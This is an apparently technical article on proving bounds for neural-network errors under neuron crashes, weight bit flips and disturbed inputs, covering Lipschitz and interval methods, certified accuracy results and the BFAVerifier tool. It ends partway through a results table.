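A sigmoid neuron's output also can't be wrong by more than 1, whatever its input. Even a corrupted weight of 10<sup>38</sup> between two hidden layers therefore can't move the network's output more than one failed neuron can. An output weight lacks this protection because no activation function follows it. In the 8-bit encoding with a scale factor of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 1.28. In the example network with small weights, this error moves the output by at most 0.25 × 1.28 × 0.1 = 0.032 if it is in a weight between the hidden layers, but by up to 1.28 if it is in an output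 weight. Rectifier networks lack this protection in every layer because a rectifier passes on positive values of any size.

Low-precision arithmetic makes every neuron slightly wrong. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui handle this case by replacing C with a separate limit on the deviation in each layer, which also avoids the gap in the proof. If rounding makes each neuron in the example wrong by up to 0.001, the output error is at most 0.00125 with small weights and 0.03 with large ones.

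*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses the same kind of layer-by-layer calculation to bound the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the deviation from earlier layers by an amplification factor and adds its own rounding error. With 16-bit numbers, the accumulated bound can become too large to certify anything.

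### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bounds tight. For the single-layer result, this means that some network comes arbitrarily close to the limit, so no better limit follows from ε, ε′ and w<sub>m</sub> alone. A particular network need not reach its limit. To do so, the crashed neurons must all have the largest weight, with the same sign, and some input must make all of them send almost 1. For that same input, the intact network must already be wrong by ε′, in the direction in which the crashes push the output.

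With more layers, more conditions must hold for the error to come close to the bound. In the example with large weights, a failure in layer 1 changes the input sum of every layer-2 neuron by up to 0.5. If each of these sums moves from −0.25 to 0.25, where the sigmoid is steepest, and all weights have the same sign, the output moves by 2.3, close to the bound of 2.5. If the sums move from 2 to 2.5, where the sigmoid is almost flat, the output moves by about 0.001. If half of the output weights are negative, the errors can cancel completely.

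Calculating the exact worst case would avoid this looseness, but it is extremely hard in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is to certify that no weight fault within a given fault model can drive a rectifier network into an unsafe region. It proves that this is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, even if "unsafe" only means that one output score crosses a threshold. No efficient general method is known for that problem. Fep is looser than the exact worst case, but computing it takes only a few multiplications per layer.

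### Random crashes instead of the worst ones

One objection to these bounds is that they are too pessimistic for real networks. They assume that the most important neurons fail on the most damaging input, but hardware faults don't target the worst case. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui soon raised this objection themselves, and with different co-authors they worked out what happens when neurons crash at random.

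Testing every possible failure is impractical for all but the smallest networks. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> ways to lose 50 neurons, and each would have to be tested with every input. The paper therefore bounds the expected error, averaged over all possible sets of crashed neurons and all inputs. For a single layer, this bound uses the mean output weight, whereas the worst-case bound uses the largest. If nine output weights are 0.01 and one is 0.5, a single crash can move the output by 0.5, but the expected error is at most 0.059.

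For several layers, they again replace each layer's largest weight with its mean weight, but the proof is flawed. Multiplying the means is valid only if neurons with large incoming weights don't also tend to have large outgoing weights. For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers of two rectifier neurons each. In layer 2, neuron A has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and neuron B's weights are all 0. If a layer-1 neuron that normally sends 1 crashes, the output changes by 1. The mean weights are 0.5, so the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is too low. A later restatement by the same group averages each neuron's incoming weights and uses the largest of these means, which gives the correct limit of 1 in this example.

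El Mhamdi and colleagues generated random networks with four layers of four neurons and tried every possible crash. For rectifier networks, the error on the worst input was about a hundred times the error on an average input, even when they chose the most damaging set of crashes for each input. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For networks with 48 neurons, trying all combinations of up to five crashes on 60,000 images took about 10<sup>11</sup> runs and two months of computing, whereas the bound can be computed from the weights alone. The measured average errors were below the bound. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, tolerated crashes better, and the more dropout was used, the further their errors fell below the bound.

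### From an expected error to a probability

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, bound the probability of a large error instead of the average error. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if random crashes increase its loss by ε or more with probability at most δ. They prove that even estimating the average error to within a fixed accuracy is NP-hard in general, because doing so would solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether any selection from a list of integers adds up to zero. They construct a network that outputs 1 exactly when its surviving inputs add up to zero, so its average output after random crashes reveals whether such a selection exists.

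To get around this, they make three assumptions. Each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p, at most about one in a thousand. Every layer has at least about a hundred neurons. And neighbouring neurons compute similar things, so that widening a layer makes the network finer-grained and reduces each neuron's influence in proportion. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the approximate change in the output if neuron i alone crashes. Then the error has

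$$\text{mean} \approx p\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{variance} \approx p\sum_i s_i^2$$

and a computer can calculate both in about the time of one normal run of the network.

Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute 0.001 each to an output of 1, and the crash probability p is 0.001. On average one neuron crashes, so the mean loss is 0.001, and the standard deviation is also 0.001. If a single neuron supplies the whole output instead, the mean loss is the same but the standard deviation is 0.032. Spreading the work over many neurons, as Clay and Séquin did, therefore makes the damage from random crashes more predictable but doesn't reduce its average.

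Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, converts these figures into a guarantee. For the network with 1,000 equal neurons, the probability of losing 0.011 or more is at most

$$\frac{0.000001}{(0.011 - 0.001)^2} = 1\%$$

The true probability is about one in a hundred million, so this guarantee is still very conservative. A stronger guarantee requires running several copies of the network and taking the median of their outputs. The median can be badly wrong only if at least half of the copies are. If each copy fails independently with a probability below one third, the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of copies. In a test on MNIST, El-Mhamdi and colleagues needed 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer to keep the probability of exceeding an error of 0.009 below one in 100,000. That is much more hardware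 than the three copies in a simple majority vote.

They also tested whether the formulas can be used to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. They trained MNIST networks of about 100 neurons with ten different amounts of dropout, then crashed 5% of the first layer. The variance formula ordered 96% of the network pairs correctly by dropout. Worst-case bounds built from products of weight norms, which are closely related to Fep, misordered a quarter to a third of the pairs. So the worst-case formulas are a poor guide to which of two networks will better withstand random crashes, even where they are valid as limits.

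The formulas rest on demanding assumptions, however. Their approximation can fail for rectifiers, whose slope jumps at zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that the predictions had the right magnitude for VGG16, a large image classifier that uses rectifiers, but this test does not extend the proof. The assumption that neurons fail independently is plausible for neuromorphic chips, which give each neuron its own circuit. On a GPU, one arithmetic unit computes values for many neurons, so a single defect can corrupt many of them at once. The defects that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance also kept recurring on the same devices. Not all failures are crashes, and in simulations by Tung and colleagues, only about half of the corrupted values were zero. Only the worst-case bounds apply to deliberate attacks.

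### The smallest weight change that alters a label

Instead of fixing the damage and bounding the error, one can fix the error and calculate how little damage it takes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, derive the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen wrong output. They work backwards from that output through the later layers to find how the layer's weighted sums would have to change. Call this required change Δz, and let a be the vector of activations that enter the layer. For a single input, the smallest sufficient weight change has the size

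$$\|\Delta W\| = \frac{\|\Delta z\|}{\|a\|}$$

where all sizes are Euclidean. A layer is thus easy to disturb if a small shift in its sums is enough to change the output, or if it receives large activations.

In the last layer, this extends Alam and colleagues' limit for a single weight, which is 0.2 when the margin is 0.4 and the activation is 2. Lowering one weight by 0.1 and raising another by 0.1 also closes the margin, but the Euclidean size of that change is only 0.14. Allowing changes in several layers can reduce the minimum size further but never increase it, because the best single-layer change is still available.

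Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points into four classes. The calculated minimum weight change was 0.42 for the first layer and about 0.10 for the last two. They then trained each layer separately to change the label with as small a weight change as possible. No change below the calculated minimum succeeded, and in the fourth layer, where the minimum was 0.104, a change of 0.110 was enough. However, the formula applies to one chosen output, and in the earlier layers a different output with the same wrong label might need a smaller change. The formula also requires the later layers to be invertible near the input, and layers with rectifiers often aren't, because rectifiers turn all negative sums into zero.

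For networks in general, Evans and Tanner offer a more cautious limit. Let γ be the margin and L<sub>θ</sub> the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights. Any weight change that alters the label, in one layer or many, must have a size of at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L_\theta}$$

Evans and Tanner applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier they had trained to misclassify certain images once someone compresses it by setting some of its weights to zero. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L<sub>θ</sub> was about 564, which gives a limit of 0.0032. Setting 10% of the weights to zero changed them by 0.0020 in total and did not change the label. The label first changed at 17%, when the total change in the weights was 0.0914, almost 29 times the limit. Part of this gap arises because compression doesn't push the weights in the most harmful direction. The limit is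 also not quite proven, because they estimated L<sub>θ</sub> at the network's current weights, and it could be larger at nearby ones.

Such a limit separates harmless bit flips from those that require other protection. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, a flip in any of the 16 lowest fraction bits changes the weight by less than 0.002. If the estimate of 0.0032 holds, no single one of these flips can change the label of that image. A flip of the sign bit or the top exponent bit changes the weight by far more than 0.0032, so the guarantee does not cover it.

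## How far can a disturbed input move the output?

Unlike a weight fault, a noisy sensor or a manipulated image changes the network's input rather than the function it computes. An engineer then needs to know how far the output for the disturbed input x′ can be from the output for the original input x. Two methods bound this distance without trying every input. One multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. The other, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer.

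### Two bounds for the same network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden rectifier neurons and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons send 3 and 1, and the output is 2. Suppose a disturbance can change each input by up to 0.1. Both sums stay positive, so the rectifiers have no effect and the output simplifies to 2x<sub>2</sub>, which can range from 1.8 to 2.2.

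The Lipschitz method measures a change by its Euclidean length. If the inputs change by a and b, the two sums change by a + b and a − b, and this change is √2 times as long as the original one. The rectifiers' constant is 1. The output layer subtracts one activation from the other, which can magnify a change by another factor of √2. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for the whole network:

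$$L \le \sqrt{2} \times 1 \times \sqrt{2} = 2$$

When both inputs change by 0.1, the change has a length of 0.141, which gives a bound of 0.283 on how far the output moves. The output can actually move by at most 0.2. The bound is higher because it applies the factor of 2 to the full length of 0.141, but that factor holds only for a change in x<sub>2</sub> alone, and x<sub>2</sub> can change by only 0.1.

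Deeper networks add a more serious source of error, because the next layer may shrink the change that one layer magnifies most. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

Interval bound propagation starts from the limits on the inputs. To find the lowest possible sum of a neuron, it combines the lower limits l<sub>j</sub> of values with positive weights and the upper limits u<sub>j</sub> of values with negative weights:

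$$\text{lowest sum} = \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j\, u_j$$

The highest sum uses the opposite limits, and the rectifier replaces any negative limit with zero. In the example, x<sub>1</sub> lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and x<sub>2</sub> between 0.9 and 1.1. The first hidden neuron therefore sends a value between 2.8 and 3.2, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. The output lies between 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 and 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, a range twice as wide as the true one. The range is too wide because the method bounds each neuron separately and doesn't require x<sub>1</sub> to have the same value in both. An output of 2.4 would need x<sub>1</sub> to be 2.1 in the first neuron and 1.9 in the second.

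For the input (1, 2), the second neuron's sum is about −1 and the neuron stays off. Interval bounds take this into account and are exact. The Lipschitz constant must hold for every input, including those that turn both neurons on, so it gives the same ±0.283 as before.

| Input | True range of the output | Interval bounds | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.72 to 2.28 |
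| (1, 2) | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.72 to 3.28 |

### Tighter bounds

In a two-hidden-layer example from Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, intervals put the output between −56 and 32, while its true range is −33 to 18.9. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds by tracking how each value depends on the inputs. A rectifier passes on its sum unchanged if the sum is certainly positive and outputs zero if it is certainly negative. The method approximates only when the sum could have either sign, by enclosing the rectifier between two straight lines. The output then lies between two linear functions of the inputs, and terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. For the input (2, 1) above, this gives exactly 1.8 to 2.2. Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness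 by splitting the problem into cases, for instance with an uncertain neuron on or off, and bounding each separately. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that violates the requirement. But 30 uncertain neurons can produce a billion cases, and no efficient method is known for the general problem. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines both techniques on GPUs. It won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

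A loose bound is safe but fails to certify many robust inputs. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) applied two methods to a small network for MNIST digits. The faster method certified 14% of the images and the tighter one 22%, while no method could have certified more than 48%. When they ran the faster method first and used the tighter one only on the images it failed to certify, they certified 36% in less than half the time the tighter method took alone. In principle, the tighter method should have certified every image the faster one did, but its solver often failed to converge.

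Designers can also train the network so that an easily computed bound becomes tight. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be weak for networks in general, but become tighter if training penalises the worst output the intervals allow. For Lipschitz bounds, designers restrict each layer to a constant of 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a change without altering its length. The product of the constants is then 1 at any depth.

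A known Lipschitz constant also gives a classifier a certified radius, and no input change shorter than this radius can alter the label. The radius is the margin divided by (√2 × L), where L is the Lipschitz constant for input changes. Evans and Tanner's limit for weight changes has the same form but uses a different Lipschitz constant.

A large margin does not by itself protect a classifier from disturbed inputs. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier whose margin is 10.2 at one photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same photograph, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

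### Controllers and estimators

For a numerical output, no margin is needed. The Lipschitz bound is itself a containment guarantee:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

If a steering network has an L of 4 degrees per unit of input change and a tolerance ε of 2 degrees, the guarantee covers every input change up to 0.5. For an estimator, interval bounds may be more useful. Suppose a network reads a distance of 30 metres from a disturbed image, and its output lies between 27 and 32 metres for every image within the permitted change. The original image is one of these, so its reading also lies in that range, and a braking system can use the lower bound of 27 metres.

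A controller can't always have a small L, because some tasks require the output to change sharply with the input. Suppose a car must steer 10 degrees left when an obstacle is 25 cm to the right of its path, and 10 degrees right when the obstacle is 25 cm to the left. The steering command must change by 20 degrees over 50 cm, so for some obstacle positions in that range, a measurement error of 5 cm will shift it by at least 2 degrees, however the designer trains the network.

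Robustness research is less developed for continuous outputs than for labels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, point out that what counts as robust for a continuous output depends on the application, whereas a changed label means the same thing in every application.

Randomised smoothing gives a bound even when L is unknown. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averages the results. Let g(x) be the exact average for a network with outputs between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> the inverse function. A result that Brau and colleagues present then gives

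$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(g(x')) - \Phi^{-1}(g(x))\big| \le \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\sigma}$$

For example, a designer could rescale steering angles between −30 and 30 degrees to values between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5 and the input change has a length of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1. An average of 0.5, which is 0 degrees, can then rise to at most Φ(0.1) = 0.54, or 2.4 degrees.

The guarantee becomes probabilistic because a computer can only estimate the average from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely the average of bounded random values is to stray far from its expected value, 10,000 runs give an estimate within 1.2 degrees of the exact average with 99.9% probability. The car's command for the disturbed input is then within 3.6 degrees of the exact average for the undisturbed input. But 10,000 runs per command are too slow for many controllers, and the average may be a bad command.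 If the network would steer 10 degrees left for half of the noisy copies and 10 degrees right for the other half, the average is straight ahead.

Sampling can also estimate the output range of the original network. If an engineer runs the network on about 4,600 random inputs from the permitted region, there is a 99% chance that at most 0.1% of the region produces an output above the highest one observed. Marzari and colleagues use such statistics to estimate the range of every hidden neuron and feed the results into a linear relaxation. At a confidence of at least 99%, their method certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case methods did. The guarantee suits random sensor noise better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for inputs that the sample missed.

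### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network is proven to classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. The table combines results from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025), which used a seven-layer network trained with interval bounds. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

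| Images | Network | Permitted change | Accuracy, undisturbed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million parameters | Euclidean length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million parameters | Euclidean length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion parameters | Euclidean length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion parameters | Euclidean length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
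| CIFAR-10 | seven layers | 2/255 in every value | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | seven layers | 8/255 in every value | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| MNIST | seven layers | 0.1 in every value | 99.2% | 98.2% |

These perturbations are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change with a Euclidean length of 36/255, spread evenly, alters each value by about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255. The same change to an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels alters each value by less than a tenth of a step. Even so, the ImageNet networks lose a lot of accuracy on undisturbed images in exchange for the guarantee.

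Certified accuracy improves with network size, however. An earlier network with 51 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet for disturbances of Euclidean length up to 1, and Hu and colleagues saw no plateau in certified accuracy up to two billion parameters. They avoided attention, the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from different parts of the input, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

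Le and Cao question how far a single result can be trusted. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. Accuracy was almost identical, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. But when every pixel could change by 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 12 points. Eleven papers, including *LipNeXt*, reported gains in certified robustness of at most 10 points and gave no confidence intervals.

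This doesn't show that those gains are due to chance. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to control the bounds, and tested perturbations at which many images were close to the limit. With training against interval bounds, the seven-layer network in the table withstands changes of 0.1 on almost every MNIST image. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained this way vary as much between seeds. A proof for one network remains valid whatever its seed, so an engineer has to verify the network that will be deployed. Choosing the seed with the best result is also risky, because on the Mars data a network's result on one half of the test images only weakly predicted its result on the other half at some perturbation sizes.

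The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. A common method for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe exploitable errors found by formally checking one certifier. In a demonstration, the certifier certified 98% of MNIST images at a radius within which attacks still succeeded.

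### Attacks that are not small

The main objection to these guarantees is that an attacker has no reason to keep the change small in the chosen measure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that rotating or shifting an image can alter it greatly by that measure while it looks much the same to a person. A sticker on a traffic sign can also be a large change. If it covers 20 × 20 pixels of an ImageNet-sized photograph, less than 1% of the area, and changes each colour value by half of its range, the change has a Euclidean length of about 17, while the largest length in the table is 1.

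Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate doesn't show whether the input has already been attacked or whether the label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have a certificate for all of them. An attacker who can see the certificates may use them to narrow the search for damaging inputs. They also fear that users will read "certified" as "secure" and neglect other defences.

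Mangal and colleagues had answered parts of this objection. They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, since a network without it is unsuitable for critical uses. Some larger changes become small if the designer describes them by their parameters. For example, rotations of an image by up to 10 degrees depend on one number, the angle, and a verifier can bound the output over that range of angles. A general notion of "looks the same to a person" can't be specified formally. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

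A certificate can also cover an input that has already been attacked. If the system checks the certificate of the input it receives, and the attacker changed the original by no more than the certified radius, the label must be the same as for the original. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but the assumption that the change was that small is often the weak point. Bounds on small changes suit sensor noise, rounding of measurements and attackers with limited access to the signal. For an attacker who uses stickers, a designer needs a different disturbance set or another kind of protection.

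### Faults and disturbed inputs together

An attacker might alter the image while the hardware is failing, or tamper with both. One guarantee can cover the two. Let f be the intended function and f<sub>d</sub> the function that the faulty machine computes. Suppose faults move the output by at most B for every input, and the intact network has the Lipschitz constant L. Adding and subtracting f(x′) splits the total error into two parts:

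$$|f_d(x') - f(x)| \le |f_d(x') - f(x')| + |f(x') - f(x)| \le B + L\,\|x' - x\|$$

The first part is the output error that the fault causes on the disturbed input, and the second is the change that the disturbance causes in the intact network's output. The total stays within the tolerance ε as long as the length of the input change is at most (ε − B)/L. With ε = 2 degrees, B = 1.2 degrees and L = 4, the limit is 0.2. For a classifier, half the margin replaces ε if B and L hold for every score.

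The bound B on the fault's effect must hold for every input, including disturbed ones, as the small network above shows. Suppose a fault raises the weight on its first hidden neuron from 1 to 1.1, which adds a tenth of that neuron's activation to the output. For the input (2, 1), the activation is 3, so the fault alone adds 0.3. The permitted input change alone adds at most 0.2. Together they can add 0.52, more than the sum of 0.5, because the changed input raises the activation to 3.2 and the fault then adds 0.32. If the application keeps the activation below 4 for all inputs, including disturbed ones, B is 0.4 and the combined bound of 0.4 + 0.283 = 0.683 is valid.

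A fault bound can serve as B only if it holds for every allowed input. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's worst-case bounds for crashed neurons meet this requirement as long as no activation exceeds 1, but Evans and Tanner's limit for ResNet18 applies to only one image. If a rectifier network's inputs can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny weight error may have no finite B, so the designer has to limit the inputs or clip the activations.

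The combined bound assumes that the worst fault and the worst input change occur together and push the output in the same direction. This is pessimistic unless an attacker controls both the faults and the input.

### Does training against attacks help against faults?

Experiments suggest that, for at least some kinds of training, networks that resist manipulated inputs do not also tolerate faults, even though smaller weights lower both L and the fault bounds for failed neurons.

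Xu and Singh tested how small weight changes affect input certificates by rounding the weights of their seven-layer CIFAR-10 network to 8-bit integers. Certified accuracy fell from 62.8% to 17.9% for changes of 2/255 in every input value, and from 35.1% to 1.1% for changes of 8/255. When they trained the network against worst-case changes to both weights and inputs, certified accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.3% and from 32.7% to 28.8%. The size of the first drop may not be typical, because rounding to 16-bit numbers, which usually has almost no effect, cut even the network's ordinary accuracy from 79% to 67%. But the experiment shows that an input certificate for the original weights can't be assumed to hold for altered ones.

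In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) studied actual fault patterns. They trained small three-layer networks on MNIST, some of them adversarially, meaning that the training data included images altered to mislead the network. They pruned some of the adversarially trained networks by removing the 20% to 80% of weights with the smallest values and then retraining. To simulate defects, they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero.

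Without faults, the adversarially trained networks classified about 90% of strongly attacked images correctly at every level of pruning. But they began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than networks with ordinary training, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel cite a 2021 study that found the same weakness in fully connected networks. They suspect that adversarial training produces a finely adjusted boundary between the classes, which weight faults distort, but they did not test this explanation.

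Pruning had no consistent effect. When faults set 40% of the weights to zero, average accuracy on unaltered images was 70% without pruning, 94% with 40% pruning and 72% with 80% pruning. These averages come from only five runs, and the unpruned network's standard deviation was 31 percentage points, so its accuracy depended heavily on which weights failed. The comparison also favours heavily pruned networks because, after 80% pruning, a 40% fault rate affects only 8% of the original number of weights. A chip that stores just the remaining weights would therefore have far fewer defects in total.

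The tested fault rates are also far above those of normal hardware, and a weight stuck at zero does much less damage than a flipped exponent bit. Adversarial training puts no explicit limit on L or B. The results therefore leave open whether networks designed for a small Lipschitz constant tolerate faults better. But they show that a designer can't infer fault tolerance from good results against manipulated images, and has to establish B separately.

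## Can a bound against bit flips be proved for a deployed network?

The worst-case formulas for failed neurons are quick to compute but often far too loose. Alam and colleagues got an exact answer by trying every fault on every input, which was possible only because their network had 256 inputs. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for larger networks. It tries to prove that no bit flip in a stated set changes the predicted label for any input in a stated region. If the label can change, it looks for a flip and an input that change it.

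### The attack model

The attacker may alter up to m parameters (weights or biases) and flip up to n bits in each. If g is the correct label and X the input region, BFAVerifier has to prove

$$\text{label}\big(f_d(x)\big) = g \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X \text{ and every such attack } d$$

For a network with K parameters of Q bits each, the number of ways to alter exactly m parameters is

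$$\binom{K}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}\right)^{m}$$

One of the test networks has 109,700 parameters. With 8-bit storage, there are about 880,000 ways to flip one bit, 18 million ways to flip up to four bits of one parameter, and 385 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters.

BFAVerifier assumes by default that the attacker alters only one parameter, and all the experiments use this setting. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the most common Rowhammer tools typically flip a single bit, and that one well-chosen flip can defeat a quantised network. The resulting guarantee doesn't cover corrupted activations, defects in the arithmetic units, or an attacker who alters two weights.

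Quantisation limits what a flip can do. The scale factor of each layer is its largest parameter, in magnitude, divided by the largest integer that the format can hold:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{Q-1}-1}$$

With 8 bits, the stored integers run from −128 to 127, so flipping bits cannot make a weight even 1% larger in magnitude than the largest original weight. A 32-bit floating-point weight has no such limit, and Zhang and colleagues consider floating-point networks so easy to compromise that searching for attacks is more useful than trying to prove that none exist.

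### A 4-bit example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, two hidden rectifier neurons and two output scores. After quantisation to 4 bits, it computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 - 0.3x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2)$$

$$y_1 = -h_1 + 0\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.857\,h_1 - 0.143\,h_2$$

For the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron is off and the second sends 1. The scores are 0 and −0.143, so the network picks the first label. The scale factor of the output layer is 1/7, and the memory holds the weight −0.143 as the integer −1, which is 1111 in binary. An attacker can flip any of these four bits:

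| Flipped bit | Stored integer | Weight | Scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 = −1 | −0.143 | 0 and −0.143 | First |
| Lowest | 1110 = −2 | −0.286 | 0 and −0.286 | First |
| Second | 1101 = −3 | −0.429 | 0 and −0.429 | First |
| Third | 1011 = −5 | −0.714 | 0 and −0.714 | First |
| Sign | 0111 = 7 | 1 | 0 and 1 | Second |

Of the 32 bits in the eight weights, only one other changes the label for this input when flipped. It is also a sign bit, belonging to the zero weight between h<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>1</sub>. Flipping it turns the weight from 0 into −8 and the first score into −1.143.

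### Checking many flips in one calculation

The simplest method is to build every altered network and verify it separately. BFAVerifier instead replaces one parameter at a time with an interval containing all its possible flipped values. It then bounds the output with a linear relaxation, which encloses each uncertain rectifier between two straight lines. Existing relaxations treat only the neurons' values as uncertain, so Zhang and colleagues extended one of them, DeepPoly, to uncertain parameters.

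Suppose each input in the example can also change by up to 0.1. The first hidden neuron stays off, and the second outputs a value between 0.9 and 1.1. The three harmless flips put the weight between −0.714 and −0.286, so the second score lies between −0.714 × 1.1 = −0.786 and −0.286 × 0.9 = −0.257. That range is below the first score, which is 0. This one calculation therefore proves that none of the three flips changes the label for any of these inputs.

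The sign flip makes the weight 1 and the second score at least 0.9, so the proof fails for that flip. BFAVerifier always puts positive and negative values of a parameter in separate intervals. With a single interval from −0.714 to 1, the second score could range from −0.786 to 1.1, so the calculation would not prove the harmless flips safe either. If an interval is still too wide for a proof, the tool halves it and tries again, if necessary until each interval contains a single value.

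This stage is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, at least in ideal arithmetic. The intervals contain every value that a flip can produce, but also some that no flip can, such as −4 in the example. The relaxation adds more looseness. The tool may therefore fail to clear a safe parameter.

For the parameters that remain, BFAVerifier writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible flip gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. In the example, the stored integer becomes

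$$\tilde{w} = -1 - \delta_1 - 2\delta_2 - 4\delta_3 + 8\delta_4$$

Exactly one switch in the network must be on, since the attacker alters one parameter. Separate switches record whether each rectifier is on or off. The commercial solver Gurobi then searches for switch settings and an input that produce a wrong label. Here it would find δ<sub>4</sub> = 1, the sign flip. If no solution exists, the label is safe against every flip. This second stage makes the method complete for rectifier networks, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Sigmoid functions have no exact description of this kind, so the tool uses only the first stage for them.

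### What BFAVerifier proved

The tests covered 4-bit and 8-bit networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to one, two or four flipped bits in one parameter. Most of the verification tasks used networks that classify MNIST digits. The rest used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks output one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

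To measure speed, Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer in 28 MNIST networks. For the 8-bit networks, checking each flip separately took 488 GPU-hours and BFAVerifier's first stage took 15, a slightly larger speed-up than the 30-fold one they claim. For the 4-bit networks, the times were 73 and 14 GPU-hours, so the speed-up was only about fivefold. A 4-bit parameter has at most 15 altered values, against 162 for an 8-bit parameter with up to four flips, so there is less repeated work to avoid. Both methods cleared between 95% and 99% of the sampled parameters, depending on the setting, and they almost always agreed.

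However, a network is safe only if all its parameters are, and the results for whole networks vary much more. Each task in the table combines one network, one input region and one limit on the number of flipped bits. In every task, the network met the requirement when no bits were flipped.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
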